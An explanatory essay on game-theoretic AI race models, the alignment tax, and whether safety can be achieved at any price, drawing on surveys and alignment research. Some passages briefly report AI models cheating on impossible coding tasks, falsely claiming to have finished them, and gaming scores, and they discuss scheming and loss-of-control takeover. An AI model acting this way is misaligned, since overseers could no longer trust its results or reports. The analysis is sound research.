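# AI race models when safety cannot be bought at any price

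## What AI race models are and what they assume about safety

An AI race model is a formal model in which several developers, representing companies or countries, compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Researchers use these models to work out how much competition adds to the risk of a disaster, by which they usually mean an event that ruins everyone, including the winner.

In most AI race models, a developer can make its system safe by taking enough precautions, such as moving more slowly, running more tests or putting more of its staff on safety research. The danger comes from competition, because a developer that takes these precautions may finish second. If no amount of precaution could make the system safe, what would follow from these models, and which of the policies that people have drawn from them would still reduce the risk?

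### The parts of a race model

Race models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, what they know when they choose, and the payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each outcome is for each player.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams of AI developers. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a precaution level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its system first, so any precaution slows a team down. The paper covers three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

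The model assumes that, after the race, the winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose s = 1 cannot fail. Other models differ in the details but keep this feature. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, for instance, each developer splits its spending between safety and performance. Safety may cost more as performance rises, but a developer can still buy it.

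Armstrong and colleagues set a team's payoff at 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The model assigns no payoff to a world in which nobody builds, because every team in it races.

Once developers can decline to build, the model must also include what each developer gets if nobody builds, called the status quo value, a. A developer with a = 0.7 would be equally content to keep the world as it is or to take a 70% chance of its own success and a 30% chance of disaster. A developer that is comfortable now and expects little from AI has an a close to 1, and one that finds life without AI barely better than catastrophe has an a close to 0. If a developer has no rivals and its system has a success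 chance p, meaning a probability p of causing no disaster, its expected payoff from building (the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is p on the same scale.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Two standard games recur in arguments about AI races, and both are easier to understand in other settings. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes an arms race between two players, treated here as countries. A country loses one unit by building weapons. If one country ends up with more weapons, it takes ten units from the other. Each cell of the table lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

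| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Country A does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds. Building is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Country B is in the same position, so both build and each gets −1, though both would have preferred the 0 they get if neither builds. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries building is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

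A story that goes back to Rousseau illustrates the other game. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or they can catch a stag if both go after it. A hare is worth 2 to a hunter, and half a stag is worth 3.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither hunter has a dominant strategy, because each does best by doing what the other does. Apart from the case where the hunters choose at random, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both hunters want the stag, but with these payoffs a hunter should go for it only if he is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too.

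People who want their country to race to build AI tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstructed that view to argue against it. In their table, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then argued that a race is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the dominant strategy, because 1 is more than 0. Their case therefore also relies on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races.

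Danger can also change which game is being played. Grace altered her arms race so that if anyone builds, everyone is destroyed and loses ten units. Building is then a mistake even against a rival that builds, because it adds the cost of building to the loss. In a milder version, the chance of destruction is 50%. Building alone then has an expected payoff of −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. Against a rival that builds, the expected payoff is −6 for building as well and −10 for holding back. Each side therefore does best by matching the other, as in the stag hunt. Grace made these numbers up and does not claim that they show which game fits the real world, but they do show that calling a situation a race does not settle which game the players are in.

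### The alignment tax

The cost of making AI safe is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what its developers intend), compared with building an unaligned one. This cost can be money, time, computing power or lost performance.

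Jan Leike roughly estimated these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he was an alignment researcher at OpenAI. A performance tax is the extra computation an aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax covers researchers, computing and pay for people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, Leike guessed this was 5–20% of the cost of developing the underlying model, GPT-3. The third tax is the time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time he wrote. He warned that the same techniques would at some point stop working on more capable models.

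The LessWrong entry describes a range of possible alignment taxes. If there is no tax, aligning a system requires no sacrifice, and nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, alignment takes away all of the system's performance and is "functionally impossible", so a developer either releases an unaligned system or gets no benefit from AI. The entry places the actual tax somewhere in between, as the likely case. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) raises the possibility that the tax is below zero, meaning that alignment brings a net gain.

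Where a technology falls in this range can depend on how powerful it has become. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) plotted the safety spending required at each level of capability. For some problems the curve flattens out once somebody finds a solution, as error-correcting codes did for noisy signals. For others, such as computer security, it keeps climbing. He expected the ratio of safety spending to capability spending to peak at some point as capability grows, and he thought the height of that peak mattered most for whether developers could coordinate to meet it. A ratio of 0.1% would be fairly easy to meet, while a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would demand very serious coordination.

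A rich enough group of governments could, at least in principle, pay even the thousandfold tax and end up with a safe system. Under the maximum tax, however, no amount of money can buy a system that is both safe and useful.

### What competition does when safety has a price

This example illustrates the difference using the payoff scale of Armstrong and colleagues, but with invented numbers. Two developers race with enmity at its maximum, so a rival's success is worth 0 to each. A developer that takes full precautions always builds a safe system, while one that skimps does so half the time. If both behave alike, each wins the race half the time. If only one takes full precautions, it wins one time in ten.

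| | B takes precautions | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.45 |
| **A skimps** | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A developer that expects its rival to skimp on safety gets 0.25 by skimping too and only 0.10 by taking precautions. Both may therefore skimp, which creates a 50% risk of disaster that they could have reduced by taking precautions. This is an assurance game, because each developer prefers to take precautions if it is sure the other will (0.50 against 0.45). A binding rule would lead both to take precautions. So would a payment worth more than 0.15 to any developer that takes them, because it would make precautions the better choice even against a rival that skimps.

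Developers face similar pressure in real markets. Leike thought that even a 10% loss in performance from making a model safer might be too much for companies selling access to language models, because their customers can switch easily. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

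If this is the problem, the remedy is either to find the will to pay the safety tax or to do research that lowers it, a distinction LessWrong credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests lowering the tax by reserving expensive, very safe systems for tasks that carry a catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1% of the total. If one task in a hundred costs ten times as much as before and the rest cost the same as before, the average cost rises by only 9%.

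If the precautions in the example did nothing, every system would cause a disaster and every number in the table would become 0. The rule or the payment might still lead both developers to take every precaution they know of, but the disaster would happen anyway. Concentrating the spending on the riskiest 1% of tasks would not help either if no amount of spending makes those tasks safe. Leaving the world as it is would be worth *a* to each developer. If *a* is above 0, both would prefer this to every outcome in the table, but the table does not include it.

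More elaborate models can also depend heavily on this assumption. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capability. With one set of numbers, a player whose rival puts everything into capability should still put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 0. This is because half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, who then builds a less dangerous system. It is an attractive argument for unilateral caution, but it requires the safety work to be effective, since otherwise there is no benefit to pass on.

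The idea of a maximum tax is ambiguous in a way that affects the payoffs. If alignment leaves a system harmless but useless, a developer that insists on it ends up roughly where it started, with a payoff of *a*. If the precautions leave the system both useful and dangerous, a developer can take every precaution, win the race, switch the system on and get a payoff of 0. Grace was describing the second case when she called it futile for safety-minded developers to win an arms race with no way to make their system safe enough to survive.

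### Coordination, delay and abstention

When no amount of spending can make a system safe, developers can still hold back, most simply by abstaining, which means not building the system at all. A single developer can decide to abstain on its own, though its rivals remain free to build. Abstention can also be widespread without any agreement. Grace observed that almost nobody eats sand, and that no treaty is needed to prevent it because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest. If building advanced AI were as plainly bad for the builder, she argued, good information might do much to prevent it.

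Delay means postponing the build in the expectation that research will make it safer later. Waiting makes sense if the required spending follows the curve Cotton-Barratt described for problems with a clean solution, which someone eventually finds and which then costs little to apply. If the tax stays at its maximum, a developer that waits for it to fall will wait forever, which amounts to abstention. In her list of ways to slow AI down, Grace acknowledged that a halt until researchers are confident of safety might permanently end some systems.

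Developers coordinate when each restrains itself on condition that the others do too. They can agree to take precautions, which is what they needed to do in the example with a finite tax, or they can agree to delay or abstain. Leike expected that if alignment research fell behind AI capabilities, the world would have to slow down or pause, which he called a very difficult coordination problem. The difficulty depends partly on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by breaking the agreement even when the others keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. In an assurance game, each developer wants to keep the agreement as long as it believes the others are keeping it, so it most needs a reliable way to check.

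## Deciding in what sense safety cannot be bought

People who doubt that spending can make advanced AI safe may think that safety is impossible in principle, that nobody yet knows how to achieve it, that achieving it takes time that money cannot shorten, or that a method exists but costs more than any developer in a race would pay. Each of these four claims changes a different part of a race model.

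We can represent these doubts with a solvability factor, q, which is the chance that maximum precautions work. The chance of success is then p = q × s, where s is the precaution level. Armstrong and colleagues' model omits q, which is equivalent to setting q = 1.

| Claim | Change to the model | What extra money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is impossible in principle | q = 0 | Nothing |
| Nobody knows a method yet | q is small or unknown | Research, which may or may not find a method |
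| Safety needs time | q rises at a fixed rate, whatever anyone spends | Nothing, though waiting helps |
| Safety costs more than a racer would pay | q = 1, with a high cost in speed | Safety, if somebody pays |

If safety merely costs too much, the standard models still apply, and so do their remedies, such as subsidies and binding rules.

Even when q is small, more precaution improves a team's chance of success, but when q is 0 it has no effect. With q = 0.2, for example, a team that raises its precaution level from 0.5 to 1 doubles its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2.

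An unknown q gives a developer a reason to do research. Suppose a developer with no rivals thinks there is a 20% chance that its precautions work perfectly and an 80% chance that they do nothing. If it has to decide now, its chance of success is 0.2, so it should not build when the status quo is worth 0.5. If research can first reveal whether the precautions work, the developer builds only if they do, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

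### Proofs of impossibility

The claim that q = 0 needs an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Some researchers have looked for one in mathematical logic. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
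- **Trust:** some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematics and computation. In its simplest form, it uses an AI system, A, that checks whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program runs forever if A answers "stops", and stops at once if A gives any other answer or declines to answer. The answer "stops" would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it, and the program does stop. A person who trusts A can thus prove that the program stops, even though A can never give that answer.

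Panigrahy and Sharan extended the theorem to safety checks, where a program counts as safe if it never enters predefined harmful states. They also showed that even if a checker's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the checker always declines to answer.

These theorems rule out a trusted checker that never errs and also handles every case that people can handle. A developer in a race model needs only one design that works, and it can discard any design its checker cannot decide about. Programmers do something similar when they write only programs they can prove will stop, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting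 problems. They add that programs that call the AI system on themselves may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose.

The theorems also concern what people can know about a system, while q concerns what the system will do. In Panigrahy and Sharan's terms, a system can be accurate without anyone trusting it. Similarly, an AI system could be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Even without certainty, the chance of success could be 0.99, and a developer with no rivals and a status quo value of 0.7 would then choose to build.

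*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about systems that modify themselves. An algorithm can check a general system at one moment, but no algorithm can ensure that the result still holds as the system changes itself. A second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor capable enough would itself need a supervisor. Only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in the relevant sense, can remain verified permanently.

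A developer could use that exception by freezing its system and checking each new version before switching it on. It would lose whatever self-modification would have added. If the frozen system is still useful, this loss is an alignment tax, perhaps a ruinous one against rivals that let their systems change freely. Deriving q = 0 from this result would also require showing that frozen systems are useless and that systems without a certificate always end in disaster, and the paper's conclusion establishes neither.

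### Superhuman AI built with present methods

The best-known argument that safety cannot be achieved today comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI.

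The argument starts from how developers make modern AI systems. Instead of writing a system line by line, they train it, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Researchers do not understand how those numbers produce the system's behavior, so developers cannot write goals into it directly or reliably read its goals afterwards. If the system is far more capable than people, its actual goals will determine what happens, and there is no reason to expect those goals to leave room for humans. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says the book expects loss of control by default.

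The prediction covers only current techniques and understanding, so it falls under the claim that nobody knows a method yet. Yudkowsky and Soares set q close to 0 for anything built soon, but their thesis leaves open whether a better science of AI could raise q.

Critics have questioned whether the book supports even this limited claim. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) treated it as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and faulted it for lacking evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted by a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the book argues abstractly about smarter-than-human intelligence and never argues for its thesis about current techniques. If that is right, either the argument covers all methods and must explain why no future one could work, or it lacks the step that connects it to current techniques.

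Some readers who agree with much of the book's warnings are less sure of its main premise. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review, counts the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz among them, though both recommend the book. The review adds that slightly different accounts of how AI might take over support substantially different research and policy agendas.

The most disputable step is the inference from "nobody understands the weights" to "nobody can make the system safe". People have long bred dogs for temperament without understanding dogs' brains, and developers might likewise get safe behavior by training and testing alone. How far they can do this is partly an empirical question, at least for present systems.

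### Safety research on present models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. The study came from Anthropic and its fellows program, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to reduce ten alignment failures: sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

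For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

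A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would score 0. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.

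The top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

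In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results count against the view that spending cannot improve safety. For failures that researchers can describe and measure, more effort produced safer models, at about $4 per hour for an agent compared with $150 for a human researcher. But the improvements were partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap. Reducing how often a chatbot fails is useful, but in a race model where a single failure can be fatal, failures must be very rare.

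Developers' own safety assessments provide broader evidence, because they draw on tests across many situations and sometimes on evidence about a model's internal workings. These assessments include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and risk reports, which give the developer's rating of the dangers. A favorable assessment suggests that p is high for the model it covers, but that may have little to do with precautions. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its developer can rate the risk as low even if none of the developer's safety methods would work on a stronger system, so the rating is not evidence about q.

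### From present models to superhuman ones

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why success on present models may not carry over to later ones. They call the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved research problem. They examine a plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next and to estimate the chance that the new one is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The hope is that this process can continue up to superintelligence if each step is small enough.

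This plan can fail because nobody finds a method, but developers would then at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. They expect such errors because much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear test of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results.

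They also have to combine evidence that shares the same weaknesses. Three independent tests that each miss a misaligned system one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand, but if the tests share a single blind spot, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten.

AI systems that do research may make these problems worse. Training rewards them for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that humans overlook. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

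Safety research can do more harm than good if it creates false confidence. In the earlier example, the developer had a 20% chance of having precautions that work, and it valued the status quo at 0.5. Suppose its research leads it to trust every method that works, but also half of those that don't. If it builds whenever it trusts the method, it succeeds 20% of the time, causes a disaster 40% of the time and keeps the status quo 40% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by never building. With these numbers, the research does harm if it leads the developer to trust more than a quarter of the methods that fail.

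The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because work on them is safer to automate, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that some dangerous failures may first appear in more capable models, where no benchmark for them exists. Their results make q = 0 hard to defend for known failures in present models but leave q uncertain for superhuman systems.

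### Time that money cannot shorten

Someone may expect a method to arrive eventually but doubt that money can speed it up. Some experiments take a long time however many researchers a developer hires. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each needed only half an hour of training. Failures that appear only when an AI system works on its own for days would take far longer to study. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

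Their study also shows that money can buy speed, since agents did in hours what would have taken human researchers much longer. So the claim that time is the bottleneck is most plausible for research that depends on long experiments, and least plausible where quick tests exist.

It also matters whether safety research can continue while AI development is halted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument for racing which holds that alignment research depends on progress in AI, because researchers need more capable systems to study and assist them. If this is right, a halt to AI development would also halt much of the safety research, and waiting would achieve little. The fixed-rate version of a race model, described in a later section, assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing while nobody builds.

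A model can include a pause without assuming that safety cannot be bought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race, with s = 0.85, or pause, with s = 1. A country that pauses gives up speed to become completely safe, so the pause buys safety. The paper's conclusions about when countries would agree to a moratorium therefore apply where q = 1. If safety advances at its own rate, a pause adds only the safety that accumulates while it lasts.

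### What AI researchers expect

The largest published survey of AI researchers had no question about q, but it gives some idea of how many would put q near 0. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Random subsets of these respondents each received one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

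A separate question was how good or bad the long-run outcome would be for humanity, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the results from the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
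| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such an outcome a probability of at least 10%. On the question that assumed very capable machines, only about one in ten gave it 25% or more. So most respondents do not put the chance of success near 0.

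One can translate these answers into the race model's terms, though the survey does not. If someone gives disaster a 5% chance, assuming that the machines exist, then p = 0.95. Since p = q × s and s cannot exceed 1, q must be at least 0.95, and higher if that person expects developers to skimp on precautions. The translation is rough because the model has only success and disaster, while the survey allowed for outcomes in between.

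After reading a summary of the alignment problem as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, 36% of the respondents called it harder than other problems in AI and 21% called it much harder. These answers fit the view that the problem is difficult but solvable better than the view that it is impossible.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues note that experts in a subject often forecast it badly. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. People asked about disaster through loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about disaster from AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more likely. The preprint also describes related research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of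 magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

Individual answers to the broadest extinction question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which asked AI models the same question. Among public figures, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The same paper found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to give the typical answer less weight.

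Particular groups can also differ greatly from the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend a public talk on the subject at Harvard.

Even most pessimists stop well short of certainty. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In the same source, Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives an estimate of 70% for the next three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition suggests he thinks some policies would help.

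Estimating q from a survey would require asking what happens if developers take every precaution they can. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer by asking 272 experts to judge risks under two scenarios, one of which assumed "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. But pragmatic efforts are less than maximum precautions, and the questions covered only the next five years.

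Modelers still need a number, and some take it from surveys. Roussel and colleagues used Grace and colleagues' results, together with an earlier survey, to support their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. That 15% is a judgment informed by the survey, because the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance of disaster is not a probability of disaster. The survey also doesn't support their assumption that a country that pauses is completely safe.

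### Sorting an argument

A reader can place an argument in one of the four classes by supposing that money is unlimited and that every developer will follow any agreed rules, and then working through these questions in order.

1. Could developers build a safe and useful system with what they know today? If so, the argument is about price. Leike's worry that customers would leave over a 10% loss in performance is an example.
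2. If not, would a method arrive after enough waiting, at a pace that spending cannot change? Then the argument is about time, and q should rise with the date.
3. If waiting alone would not do it, might research find a method, with no guarantee that it will? Then nobody knows a method yet, and q is small or unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis belongs here.
4. Does the argument show that every possible method would fail, including methods that offer a good chance of safety without proof? Only then is q = 0.

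## Solving the racing-to-the-precipice model with and without effective precautions

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is simple enough to solve by hand, so it is useful for seeing what changes when precautions may not work. Armstrong and colleagues released it as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used it to study a plan for sharing the winner's profits, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended it to races that luck can decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it when discussing how racing could lead to a loss of control.

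### How the race works

The race has n teams, and each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. The team with the highest c − s wins. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses s = 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 that chooses s = 0.2 and scores 0.4.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ = 10, it gains only a tenth of that difference, so it has much less reason to skimp on safety.

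With enmity e, the winner's expected payoff is s and every other team's is (1 − e)s. Winning is therefore worth e × s more than losing to an equally careful rival. This difference shrinks as the teams become more reckless, until cutting precautions further to win is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its precautions to s = 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and this remains true as both lower their precautions. But once both reach s = 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, and a team that drops to 0.4 gets only about 0.24. It still wins 59.5% of the time, but the added risk of failure outweighs the extra wins.

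Armstrong and colleagues call this downward movement a ratchet. It stops at the Nash equilibrium, where each team in this example gets half the payoff it would have got if both had stayed at s = 1.

### When no team knows its capability

The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Because the teams are all in the same position, we can expect them to choose the same safety level s, which gives each a 1/n chance of winning.

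If one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Since winning is worth es more than losing, the team gains εes/µ. However, its system is now slightly more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams n and their enmity e, and falls as µ increases. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 0.50 for two teams and 0.80 for five.

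Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where teams do not know their own capability was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, because organizations knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more skeptical and treat complete ignorance as a lower bound, since countries usually have at least some understanding of how to build a new technology.

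### When teams know more

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it can adjust its precautions to match. A weak team rarely wins, so it loses little by making its system less safe, and it skimps. The same comparison of gains and costs as before gives the equation

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. The solution is a straight line, s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is s = x/2. If µ is also 1, even the strongest possible team chooses s = 0.5, the level that everyone chose when they were ignorant, and all weaker teams choose less. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its average precaution level is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

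If everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, with e = 1. If the leader chose s = 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the second team could win with any s below 0.2. To prevent this, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.3. The second team could then win only by giving up all chance of success.

When there is less enmity, the leader can be more careful, because the second team minds losing less. In general, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. The second team could then barely overtake the leader by choosing s − Δ, but it would do no better than the (1 − e)s it gets by letting the leader win.

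The table gives the results for all three cases. The formulas apply when µ is low enough that no winner reaches full precautions.

| What teams know | Winner's precaution level | Risk of disaster | Risk if n = 2, e = 1, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 1/2 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 2/3 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 2/3 |

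For higher values of µ, the risk is 0 when teams know nothing and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when each team knows only its own capability. When everything is public, the formula in the table gains the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). Raising µ from 1 to 2 in the two-team example changes the three risks to 0, 0.33 and 0.42.

The model's best-known and most surprising result is that the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity (e) and µ. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 0.78 if teams know only their own capability and 0.67 if all capabilities are public. At high µ, private information is safer. A winner that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires all the teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, a single close rival is enough to make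 a strong leader skimp on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this part of the result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their two-country version, a higher score only improves a country's odds, by an amount that depends on a "decisiveness" parameter, m. A lead of 0.1 gives a country a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and an 88% chance at m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the public-information version approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6. When m is low, a small lead matters less, so a country gains little by skimping on safety against a close rival, and learning that a rival is far behind can make the race safer.

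The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly to catch up. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 illustrates the opposite danger. It revealed that the two countries were close and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite program that he had not treated as urgent. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they can't show how decisive an AI race would be.

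### Remedies when precautions work

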